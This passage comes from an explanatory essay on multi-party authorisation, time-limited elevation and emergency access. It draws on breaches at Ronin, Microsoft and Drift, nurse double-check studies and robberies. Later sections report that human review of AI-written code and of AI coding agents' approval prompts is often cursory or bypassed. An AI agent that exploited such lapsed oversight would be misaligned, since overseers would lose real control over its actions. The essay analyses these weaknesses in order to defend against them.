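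The software may have limited the choice of threshold. Speakers on *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode about the failure, said that Helios didn't yet support a 2-of-3 rule, although other voting systems did. They were working out some of the details as they talked, so this is less certain than the association's own account. IACR has said it will adopt a 2-of-3 threshold and give trustees a written procedure for managing their keys.

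Rerunning the vote delayed the result by about a month. The second vote presumably worked, because a March 2026 press release quoted Allison Bishop, the previous vice-president, as president (RSAC, 2026). An organisation that protected its only backup with the same 3-of-3 rule would permanently lose access to the data if one of the three keys were lost.

### Ronin's nine validators

Ronin is a blockchain network that Sky Mavis built for its online game, Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their deposits and released them when five of nine validators signed. A validator is a computer that checks and approves transactions with its own key. Ronin's *Community Alert* reports that on 23 March 2022 an attacker used stolen keys to forge two withdrawals, taking 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency linked to the dollar. Together they were worth about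 $600 million.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. ForkLog reported that the attacker got into the company's systems by phishing one employee and gained access to those four keys, one short of the five signatures required.

The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a group that supported the game and ran its own validator. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked the group for help with heavy traffic, and the group allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. According to the company's own account, quoted by The Block, the arrangement ended in December but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later, the attacker used it from inside Sky Mavis's systems to get the last signature.

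This 5-of-9 rule would have been harder to defeat than 4-of-5 if the nine keys had been held independently. With a 0.02 chance of compromise for each holder, an attacker would get five keys with a probability of about 0.0000004. But anyone who broke into Sky Mavis could produce five signatures. If the chance of breaking into that one company was also 0.02, the risk was about 50,000 times higher.

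Revoking the old permission would have cut the combined risk to about 0.002, a tenth of what it was, because an attacker inside Sky Mavis would then have needed one more key from the five other validators. The risk would still have been thousands of times higher than with nine independent holders, because one company would still have held four of the nine keys.

Ronin discovered the theft on 29 March, six days after it happened, when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. A simple check of the bridge's balance against what it owed its users could have revealed the theft much sooner, though it wouldn't have recovered the money.

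Within about a month, Sky Mavis had increased the number of validators to 11, and The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) reported a plan for 100. Even 100 validators would give little protection if one company or hosting provider controlled enough of them to reach the threshold. Sky Mavis and the Axie DAO would also have to keep track of every permission that lets one validator sign for another. Nobody would have had to remember to revoke the November 2021 permission if it had expired automatically.

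## Time-limited elevation and emergency access

Under time-limited elevation, which vendors often call just-in-time access, actors hold no strong privileges by default. They request one for a stated purpose, and it expires automatically at a set time. Ronin's forgotten permission had no automatic expiry.

Barrett and colleagues describe scheduled and on-demand forms of temporary access. An engineer who is on call for a week can belong to a privileged group whose membership expires when the shift ends, or can request access when a task comes up. Barrett and colleagues find temporary access useful where a system has no narrow permission for the task. In that case, a company can still limit how long someone holds the broader permission.

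### From request to expiry

Suppose a company has charged a customer twice, and Dana, the engineer who wanted to delete an old database, has to correct the payment record. Her ordinary account can't open payment records. This restriction matters more than any later step, because an elevation system adds little protection if the company's old administrator accounts still work.

Dana's request states the record, the change, how long she needs and the customer's complaint number. Software checks that the complaint exists, is still open, concerns this customer and is assigned to Dana. Barrett and colleagues call this a structured justification. Software could not check a typed reason such as "fixing billing". They suggest that companies tighten the rule in stages. At first, any open ticket might let support staff see customer records. Later, the company could restrict them to the relevant data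 for the right customer, for a limited time and with the customer's approval. The check is weak if Dana can open tickets herself, since she could then write her own reason.

Some requests also need an approver. The company might automatically let Dana read one record if she has a valid ticket, but ask her colleague Eli to approve any change to a payment.

The system then gives Dana a credential, typically a signed token that contains her identity, her permissions and an expiry time. Each server checks the signature and the time before it runs her commands. The company could instead add her account to a privileged group and have a program remove it two hours later, but if that program crashes, she keeps the privilege. A token expires even if the elevation system is down. However, it is harder to cancel early, because a server that checks only the signature and the time will accept a revoked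 token until it expires.

When elevated access expires, the system has to end open sessions as well as block new logins. If servers check the access token only at login, an administrator can log in a minute before it expires and keep working all afternoon. Changes made during the elevation can also outlast it. In two hours, an administrator can open a second account, install a new key or schedule a program to run every night. If the elevation includes the power to grant privileges, the administrator can use it to make their own elevated access permanent.

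Afterwards, a reviewer compares the ticket with what Dana did. The complaint concerned one customer, so if she opened 40 customers' records, she has to explain why. Barrett and colleagues add that engineers can use the requests to find tasks that repeatedly need strong access, then build narrower tools for them.

### Three clocks

"Time-limited" can refer to three different things, and a system can get one of them right and the others badly wrong.

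| Clock | Starts when | If the time is too long | If the time is too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a privilege lasts | The system grants it | A thief or a mistake has more time to do damage | It expires in the middle of a repair |
| How long an approval stays valid | The approver signs | Somebody can use it after circumstances have changed | The approver has to sign again |
| How long an approved change must wait | The last required approver agrees | Urgent changes arrive late | Nobody has time to object |

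The limits on privileges and approvals are maximums, while the waiting period, often called a timelock, is a minimum.

Dana's deletion of the database orders-2019 could involve an expiring approval, a temporary privilege and a delay. At 10:00 on Monday, Eli approves her request for permission to delete it, and his approval lapses at 11:00 if she hasn't used it. At 10:30 she uses it to get the privilege, which lasts until 12:30. At 10:45 she orders the deletion. The company makes large deletions wait 48 hours, so the server will delete the database at 10:45 on Wednesday. Dana doesn't need to keep her privilege until then, because the server stores the order.

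On Tuesday an auditor asks for the 2019 orders, and a colleague cancels the deletion. Eli's approval, which was reasonable on Monday, is now wrong. Shorter time limits on the privilege and the approval would not have saved the database, because Dana used both promptly.

### How much exposure elevation removes

Suppose a company has 20 administrators whose accounts always have full privileges. Over a 168-hour week, that adds up to 20 × 168 = 3,360 hours of privileged access. If each administrator instead has elevated access only twice a week, for two hours each time, the total is 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 hours, or 2.4% of the original.

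Time-limited elevation protects much better against some threats. A thief who buys one administrator's password and tries it at a random moment has a 2.4% chance of finding the account elevated, and can't do much otherwise. A command typed into the wrong window during the other 97.6% of the week will probably fail. Time-limited elevation does less to prevent mistakes in the privileged work itself, because the administrator is elevated while doing it.

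Time-limited elevation also does much less against an intruder who stays. Suppose malicious software is running on the machine of an administrator who has a two-hour elevation every 84 hours. If the software stays for t hours, the chance that it is there during at least part of an elevation is (t + 2)/84, up to a maximum of 1.

| How long the intruder stays | Chance of catching an elevation |
|---|---|
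| A moment | 2.4% |
| 8 hours | 12% |
| 24 hours | 31% |
| 48 hours | 60% |
| 82 hours or more | 100% |

The 97.6% reduction in privileged hours only delays an intruder who can wait three and a half days. Real administrators elevate mostly in office hours, which makes their elevations easier to predict. The intruder may not have to wait at all, because software that controls Dana's machine can request an elevation in her name.

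Intruders can compromise a device and wait for its user to gain more access. In 2021, a hacking group got into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login to use on that device, and the intruders captured a login token and reused it, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

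Other controls have to deal with the patient intruder. A second person may question an elevation that Dana never mentioned, and a confirmation on a separate phone stops the software from requesting one alone. Neither prevents the software from acting during an elevation that Dana did request. The damage then depends mostly on how narrow the privilege is. An intruder can do little with two hours of permission to correct one payment record, but could probably do anything with two hours of full control over every server.

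### Microsoft's 2016 signing key

A short-lived token gives little protection if the key that signs it lasts for years, because whoever has the key can sign new tokens. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens and read mail at 22 organisations and in more than 500 individual accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

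Microsoft created the signing key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The key belonged to an older system for consumer accounts, in which staff replaced keys by hand and infrequently. Microsoft's system for business accounts replaced keys automatically. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to the manual process and stopped replacing the consumer keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had no automatic alert to tell staff how old an active key was.

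Microsoft had set a date to retire the key, but the key did not expire automatically. Someone had to retire it, and when that work stopped, the key remained valid. By 2023 Microsoft no longer intended to sign new tokens with the key, but its mail servers still accepted tokens signed with it. To retire a signing key, a company has to stop using it and make every server reject it.

The key was also a consumer key, which should never have given access to business mail. It did so only because of a flaw in the software that checked tokens. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert that the department's staff had written. The alert used a log that came only with Microsoft's more expensive licence.

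It's hard to say how much retiring the key on time would have helped, because Microsoft does not know how or when the group got it. If the servers had refused the key from March 2021, a stolen copy would have been useless in 2023, no matter when it was stolen. But the group might have stolen a newer key instead. Expiry forces thieves to act sooner or steal again, which gives the owner more chances to notice them.

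The outage also shows why organisations put off this work. Replacing a key can lock out legitimate users immediately, while leaving an old key in place does no visible harm for years. Microsoft avoided another outage but took on a risk that it wasn't measuring. Automatic replacement, with the old and new keys both valid for a few days, would have reduced both risks.

### The Drift theft

Drift was an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people traded, lent and borrowed cryptocurrency. On 1 April 2026, thieves took control of its settings and emptied most of its accounts. Drift first estimated the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), and Drift's *Incident Recovery Update* later itemised losses of $295.7 million. A Security Council of five signers controlled the exchange's most powerful settings. Any two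 signers could approve a change, which took effect at once.

The thieves collected the approvals in advance, using a Solana feature called a durable nonce. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that a Solana transaction normally includes a reference to the recent state of the network and expires about a minute after signing. A durable nonce replaces that reference with a value stored in a separate account, and the signed transaction stays valid until someone changes the value. This is useful for people who sign on an offline computer, but it also lets whoever holds the signed transaction choose when to use it. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing a transaction, but the thieves needed each one only once.

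#### What Drift has said

Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* summarises a timeline that Drift published the day after the theft. On 23 March somebody created four durable nonce accounts, two linked to members of the council and two controlled by the attackers. On 27 March Drift made a planned change to the council because a member was being replaced. By 30 March there was a new nonce account for a member of the new council, and Drift concluded that the attackers again had effective access to two of the five signers. On 1 April Drift made a test withdrawal from its insurance fund, and the attackers took over soon after.

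Drift said its code had no bug and that it had found no evidence of stolen keys. It thought the attackers had probably obtained the approvals by deceiving its staff. Drift later said, according to The Record, that people posing as a trading firm had met its staff in person and discussed trading strategies with them for months. Experts suspected North Korea from the start, Garcia reported in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026). In June, Drift (2026) announced that Mandiant, a security company it had hired, had attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

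#### What outside analysts reconstructed

Every transaction on Solana is public, so outsiders could work out much of how the theft happened. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, found that the attackers submitted two prepared transactions at about 16:05 UTC, roughly two seconds apart. The first created a proposal to make the attackers the exchange's administrator and recorded one council member's approval. The second added another member's approval and carried out the proposal.

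The attackers then removed the exchange's other defences. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) reports that they had created their own currency three weeks earlier, with only about $500 of real money behind it. In a single transaction, they made the exchange accept this currency as security for loans, set its price from a source they controlled, and raised the withdrawal limits too high to have any effect. They deposited the worthless currency and borrowed real money against it. BlockSec counted 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

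Both analyses conclude that the attackers tricked the signers into approving something that looked routine. That is plausible and fits Drift's statement, but it's an inference, because the blockchain records what people signed and not what their screens showed. The evidence for the missing waiting period is better. BlockSec and c4lvin both report that the delay was set to zero. Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing*, a disclosure document about the rebuilt exchange, states that Drift moved the council to a 2-of-5 rule with no delay on 26 March, less than a week before the theft. (Drift's own timeline puts the change of council a day later.)

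#### Which clock would have helped

Approvals that expired would have made the theft harder, because the attackers would have had to submit each one within about a minute of getting it. Unless they could trick both members at almost the same time, a half-approved proposal to hand over the exchange would have been in the public record while they worked on the second member. But attackers can replace approvals that are no longer valid. BlockSec concluded that the change of council on 27 March invalidated the approvals the attackers had already collected, and they replaced them within three days.

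A waiting period would probably have helped more, because it works even when the approvals are recent and the signers don't know anything is wrong. c4lvin proposed at least 48 hours for changes of this kind, but someone would still have had to notice the pending change. Drift warned its users about two hours after the takeover and paused the exchange nearly two and a half hours after the takeover, at 18:31 UTC. A ten-minute delay would therefore have achieved nothing. Even 48 hours might not have been enough without an alarm, and c4lvin found no sign of one.

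### Making a waiting period work

Reviewers need to see exactly what will happen, and at least one of them has to be able to stop it. *Use Case Specific Requirements*, a set of guidelines for organisations that use jointly controlled wallets, treats this as the main purpose of a timelock. It says the delay can be short or even zero, as long as the full transaction is on the blockchain after signing and there is a final opportunity to review and cancel it. A delay of zero seems too weak for a case like Drift's, where the attackers' second transaction both approved the change and carried it out. A reviewer would have had no time to act unless a different party had to trigger the last step.

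The guidelines also suggest a separate veto group, smaller than the approving group. Two signers who have been tricked are unlikely to cancel their own approvals, so people whom the attackers haven't deceived should hold the power to cancel.

Attackers will also try to shorten the delay. In the guidelines' arrangement, the timelock is its own administrator, so any change to who may propose, cancel or execute must also wait out the delay. Changes to every setting that other defences depend on should have to wait too. Drift had withdrawal limits that might have slowed the thieves, but an administrator could raise them instantly. Bybit's signers could replace their wallet's program just as quickly.

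Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) reported that Wormhole, a service that moves currency between blockchains, had delayed two of the thieves' transfers until late July. At the prices in Drift's list of losses, the transfers were worth about $5.3 million, or just under 2% of the total loss. Most of the stolen money had left by other routes.

Drift promised to enforce waiting periods on all critical administrative changes, with alerts, and to disable durable nonces for its signers. It has since reopened as Velocity and, according to Blockworks, now has "cold", "warm" and "hot" administrator keys. Changes made with the warm keys take effect only after a delay. Raydium, another Solana exchange, says that transactions under its 3-of-4 rule expire after a fixed time. These are the exchanges' own descriptions, and they don't show how well the arrangements would withstand a deception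 that lasts for months.

Velocity also has a slow route for making changes and a fast one for emergencies. A proposal from governance token holders takes eight days, made up of four days of voting, a two-day cooldown and a further two-day hold. The Security Council can take emergency actions that bypass the vote. An exchange may well need this power, but an attacker will target the emergency route if it is easier to use.

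### Emergency access

A faulty update can make a company's authorisation system deny access to everyone, including the engineers who could repair it. Emergency access, also called break-glass access after fire alarms behind glass panels, lets those engineers go round the system and fix it. Barrett and colleagues define it as a complete bypass of authorisation, so it can be the most dangerous privilege in the company.

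Barrett and colleagues advise restricting emergency access heavily, generally to the team responsible for keeping the service running. At Google, being inside the company's network normally gives an employee no special access. Emergency access to the network controls is an exception, because staff can use it only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. That security can partly replace software identity checks when those checks no longer work. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the irony of relying on location in a system that otherwise doesn't trust it.

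The teams that run the service should test emergency access regularly. Otherwise, a company may find out during an outage that the emergency password is in an online vault that relies on the login system that has failed. A good test also checks that using the access triggers the alarm and that the access ends afterwards.

**Monitoring and review.** Barrett and colleagues say that staff should closely monitor every use of emergency access. Their example is a team that reviews the past week's emergency sessions at its regular meeting. Colleagues who know the work can notice when someone keeps opening an unusual resource for no good reason. A central security team looks for patterns across the company, because an attacker who moves from team to team may cause only one or two odd events in each. It can also set hidden alarms that most employees don't know about. The two kinds of review suit different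 threats, since close colleagues may be too trusting and a central team may not understand what it is looking at.

Emergency sessions usually grant broad access and leave vague logs, so even good reviewers have limited evidence. A company can regain some control by routing emergency work through a single restricted machine that has no internet access and connects only to the servers that need repair.

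#### When the exception becomes routine

Barrett and colleagues warn that use of emergency access can become "an everyday occurrence". This can happen without bad intent. If normal approval takes half an hour and emergency access takes one minute, a busy engineer will be tempted to call many things an emergency.

Suppose a team makes 100 high-impact changes a month. If two of them use emergency access, the team can examine both carefully, and an attacker who opens a third session with a stolen account will stand out. If 60 use it under the same written policy, the approval rule covers only the other 40, reviewers skim the emergency sessions, and the attacker's session is easy to miss.

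Punishing people for overusing emergency access may teach them to hide it or to hesitate in a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues treat repeated use as a sign that the normal tools lack something. If engineers use emergency access every week to restart a stuck program, the company should build a narrow command for restarting it. Each command like this leaves fewer reasons to use emergency access and makes the remaining uses easier to judge.

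### When waiting does harm

The most serious objection to requiring approval is that the delay can do more harm than the danger it guards against. A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for someone to approve access to the patient's allergy record. An engineer facing an outage at three in the morning may not find an approver awake. NIST similarly cautions against dual authorisation where public safety needs an immediate response, and Barrett and colleagues accept that waiting for approval can also slow people's ordinary work.

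A few minutes of delay can determine whether requiring approval for urgent repairs is worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outage costs a company $5,000 a minute, it makes 40 urgent repairs a year, and approval adds five minutes to each. The yearly cost is 40 × 5 × $5,000 = $1 million. If approval prevents a $100 million disaster that would otherwise have a 0.5% chance of happening each year, it saves an average of $500,000 a year, which is less than it costs. If the company cuts approval time to one minute, the cost falls to $200,000 and approval saves more than it costs. A real company would have to guess the disaster's probability, but it can measure and reduce the time approval takes.

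Much of the delay is avoidable. Scheduled elevation gives the engineer on call the necessary privileges before anything breaks. A company can also prepare narrow emergency operations, such as restoring the previous version of a program, and let one person run them. For anything broader, an emergency route can skip the slow steps but still require a second person's approval. Barrett and colleagues note that multi-party authorisation can let engineers skip code review during an incident without giving anyone broad power to act alone. When a doctor urgently needs a patient's record, it is better to allow access immediately and review it afterwards, since wrongly opening a record does far less harm than missing an allergy.

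Many of the most dangerous changes are rarely urgent. An exchange has little reason to replace its administrator within the hour, so a two-day wait would have caused Drift almost no inconvenience. Delays are riskier for software repairs. If thieves are exploiting a bug, a 48-hour wait holds back the repair as well, and on a public blockchain other thieves may find the bug by examining the pending repair.

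One solution is to make stopping easier than starting, as with a chemical plant's automatic shutdown. An exchange could let one person pause withdrawals immediately but require two people and a waiting period to change its program. The thieves then can't take anything more while the repair waits. A second page of the wallet guidelines, also titled *Use Case Specific Requirements*, says that no single group of signers should be able both to pause a system and to upgrade it, unless a timelock delays the upgrades.

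A ventilator or an aircraft in flight can't be paused safely. Even on an exchange, a pause traps customers' money while prices move, and a malicious employee could use it for blackmail. To limit the harm, one person's pause could end automatically after 24 hours unless two others extend it, and the same person could be barred from starting another that week.

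## Whether a second person catches the error or the crime

An approval can name the exact operation, carry a valid signature and expire on time, and still be worthless because the approver clicked "yes" without reading it. The case for a second approver depends on five premises about that person:

1. Understanding: the approver can tell what the operation would do.
2. Attention: the approver actually examines it.
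3. Independence: the approver forms a judgement without leaning on the requester's.
4. Freedom: the approver can refuse without suffering for it.
5. Honesty: the approver is not helping the requester, willingly or under threat.

If all five hold, a bad request gets through only when two people fail separately. Suppose an engineer overlooks 10% of the dangerous mistakes in their own requests, and a colleague independently overlooks 10% of those, so 1% get through. If the colleague mostly trusts the engineer's explanation and overlooks 80% of the mistakes the engineer missed, 8% get through, which is little better than the 10% that would get through without a second person.

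The signers at Bybit did not understand the transaction they were signing because they saw a false description of it. Researchers have studied checkers' attention and independence most closely in hospitals, where nurses check each other's doses.

### Nurses checking each other's doses

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the chart, works out the dose and examines the syringe without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" and the second looks to confirm that dose.

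In 2016, seven observers with nursing or pharmacy training spent 22 weeks at a children's hospital in Sydney watching 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. They recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had a second check then compared what the children received with their charts. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses and explained at length that the second check had to be independent. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%.

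| Hospital policy | Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | Errors per 100 doses without one | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double-check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except bad timing, so the count includes minor errors. An odds ratio below 1 favours double-checking. For the required checks, the interval runs from a useful reduction in the odds of an error to a modest increase, partly because so few doses went unchecked. The result suggests that primed checks add little. It provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because the nurses hardly ever did them.

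The optional checks did better. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, which suggests they asked when they were unsure. A colleague who hears "I'm not certain about this dose" probably looks harder than one doing the twentieth compulsory check of the shift. But nurses who chose to check were also less likely to be doing two things at once, which could reduce errors by itself. The researchers adjusted for differences between nurses and their circumstances, but they couldn't account for all of them without random assignment.

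Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 nurse-hours a day, or A$2.7 million a year.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 hospital studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. It rated three of the studies as good quality. Of those, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association between double-checking and errors, and one measured only how often nurses complied with the double-checking rule. Across all 13 studies, compliance ranged from 52% to 97%. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients.

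This is a weaker claim than saying double-checking fails, though people easily confuse the two. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later review, cites Koyama and colleagues as having found that double-checking "is not an effective intervention". The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, accepted that good studies are lacking but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. Both sides can be right about the evidence, since hardly anyone has tested the kind of check the institute recommends.

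One randomised simulation does support a second check. Seven of the 21 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses told to double-check caught a planted error, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to use a single check. The groups were small, and two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the error.

People can also skip all or part of a required check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks or do them badly. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse nearby. Some nurses deliberately skipped checks they considered low-risk. Zhao and colleagues also warn that each checker may rely on the other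 to be careful.

### From the ward to the server

An approver who reads the requester's explanation before looking at the operation is primed in the same way as a nurse. Interruptions and heavy workloads affect both, and in neither case does a record of two names show that two people thought about the decision.

Computer systems have some advantages. Software can refuse to act until somebody else has approved, so staff can't skip the step as nurses can. It can also compare two people's entries automatically. Deleting an old database can usually wait until a suitable approver has time to think, whereas a patient may need a dose now.

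However, an engineer who reviews requests may find it harder to stay attentive. The Sydney nurses made errors so often that a careful checker would have found one on most shifts, but an engineer might approve thousands of requests before seeing a dangerous one, and would get little practice at recognising it. The hospital studies also counted honest mistakes, which nurses weren't trying to get past a colleague, whereas a thief will design the request to look routine. But knowing that someone else will look at the request might deter a thief, and these studies didn't measure deterrence.

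### When requests outnumber careful readers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each of them merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, an active developer was writing an average of 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

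The company's volume of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
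| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers have a fixed amount of careful attention and just click "approve" on everything else. Because there were more reviewers, the total number of changes with a human comment still rose by roughly two thirds, but the amount of code rose much faster.

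A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong. Reviewers also weren't approving AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes over time, nor did they become more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence about security, because developers can't reverse a hidden backdoor until they find it. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, whose developers chose when to start using the tools. Late in the period, the company deliberately sent some changes through automatic approval,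 so overload explains only part of the fall in human review.

Public code repositories show low review rates too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes written by AI agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though somebody may have read those changes without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations with AI projects and found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only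 about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so the agents can't account for all of the difference.

#### Ninety-seven per cent approval

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI model writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its original default mode, it asks the developer to approve each command or file change. This leads to what Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* called "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

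Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It is hard to tell from that rate alone whether users are reading the prompts. If 999 commands in 1,000 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who had stopped reading.

Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which the right answer was known. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

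Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low number, since it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a destructive command could not harm their own work. People protecting their own projects would probably do better, but this seems unlikely to explain all of an 86% failure rate. The decline over a session is more informative, because testers had little at stake throughout.

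Developers also bypass approval prompts. Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the prompts or turned off prompts for system commands. A company that requires too many approvals may get fewer approvals based on actual review than if it required them only for dangerous commands.

### Saying no to a senior colleague

An approver can read a request carefully, see that something is wrong and approve it anyway. Barrett and colleagues extend their warning about requests from managers to those from senior engineers. A senior engineer may have no formal power over the approver, but the approver may assume that the engineer knows better. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a dose that a senior nurse has prepared.

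The case for Google's two remedies, later referral to a security team and independent audits, rests on professional judgement. Barrett and colleagues give no figures for how often engineers feel this pressure or how much the remedies help, and they concede that audits can also become rubber stamps.

Auditing a random sample of approvals is much more likely to catch repeated abuse than a single improper request. If auditors examine 10% of approvals, a manager who pushes through one improper request has a 90% chance of escaping the audit, but a manager who does it 20 times has a 12% chance of escaping every time. However, one request may be enough to empty a treasury or copy a secret, and an audit a week later can't undo either. For operations like these, an organisation should audit every approval and let the approver refer a request to the security team before it runs. The system should hold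 the request until the team answers.

Hiding the requester's name would remove some of the pressure on approvers, but it would also deprive them of useful information. A request to delete customer records looks very different if it comes from someone who has never worked on that database. A compromise might be to let approvers pass a request to another approver without giving a reason, so they can decline without a confrontation.

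### Accomplices and hostages

The argument for a second approver also assumes that thieves can't get both people on their side. Pedersen opens his history of two-person control with two robberies in which they did.

At about 6.30 am on 26 November 1983, six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held the keys to its vault, and each knew only part of the combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and threatened to kill them until they gave in, then left with three tons of gold. One employee, who pretended to be a victim, had given the gang a front door key, information about the alarms and the two guards' identities.

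The insider only needed to know which two people controlled the vault, and did not have to be one of them. Dividing the combination between two guards would have stopped either guard from stealing the gold alone. It would also have stopped this insider if he had not had accomplices willing to use violence.

By Pedersen's account, the gang that robbed the Northern Bank in 2004 needed no willing insider. On the evening of 19 December, some of its members held a bank official's family hostage. Others, posing as police officers, took over his supervisor's home and kidnapped the supervisor's wife. The next day both men went to work as usual, without knowing what had happened to their families. After their colleagues left at six, the two men let the robbers in, and the theft took another two hours.

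The two officials were independent in the ordinary sense, since neither wanted to rob the bank, but both consented because the same gang threatened them. A third keyholder would have made the robbery harder by giving the gang another house to take over, but they could still have used the same method. A vault that nobody could open in the evening might have protected the bank better, because the officials could not have given the robbers what they wanted.

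The two robberies show that two-person control mainly protects against people acting alone. It offers less protection against a group with inside information and the means to frighten people. Two cases can't show how often the control fails, especially since there is no record of the thefts that never happened because a thief couldn't find an accomplice.

### Sagan's argument against more guards

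After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this could make the facilities less secure. The three mechanisms he describes also apply to approvers.

A dishonest guard can cause a **common-mode error**, also called a common-cause failure. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her. Suppose each guard at a site has a 0.1% chance of being willing to help thieves and could do so alone, and that each has a 50% chance of noticing an intruder. Ten guards would notice 99.9% of intruders, so adding 30 more would barely improve detection, but it would raise the chance that at least one guard is dishonest from 1% to about 4%.

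**Social shirking** means that people make less effort when they share a duty. One approver who feels solely responsible might catch 60% of bad requests. If two approvers each relax and catch 35%, together they catch about 58%, even if their failures are independent. Adding the second approver would then double the work and catch slightly fewer bad requests.

**Overcompensation** means taking more risks because a safeguard exists. An engineer who knows that a colleague checks every deletion may stop checking the name of the database. If an approver catches half of all bad requests but engineers become careless and make twice as many, the same number get through as before.

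In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested the argument by simulating a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. A simulation can show that a mechanism would produce this effect under the simulation's assumptions, but not how often it does so in real organisations. Zhao and colleagues' report of nurses relying on each other provides some real-world evidence for shirking, though it comes mainly from interviews and doesn't measure the effect.

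The comparison between guards and approvers is also imperfect, because a new guard with a key can do harm, while a new approver whose consent is required in addition to everyone else's can only block. The danger from insiders therefore comes from enlarging the pool of people eligible to approve. If any one of 40 colleagues can approve a request, a dishonest requester needs just one accomplice among them.

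Sagan's mechanisms imply that extra people add less and less protection and can eventually reduce it, but not that one guard is better than two. An organisation still has to decide how many are enough, which is the question in the title of a published reply, Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). Requiring a second approver makes theft by one dishonest employee much harder, but a fourth probably adds little unless that person checks something the others don't.

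### Measures with some support

| Measure | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
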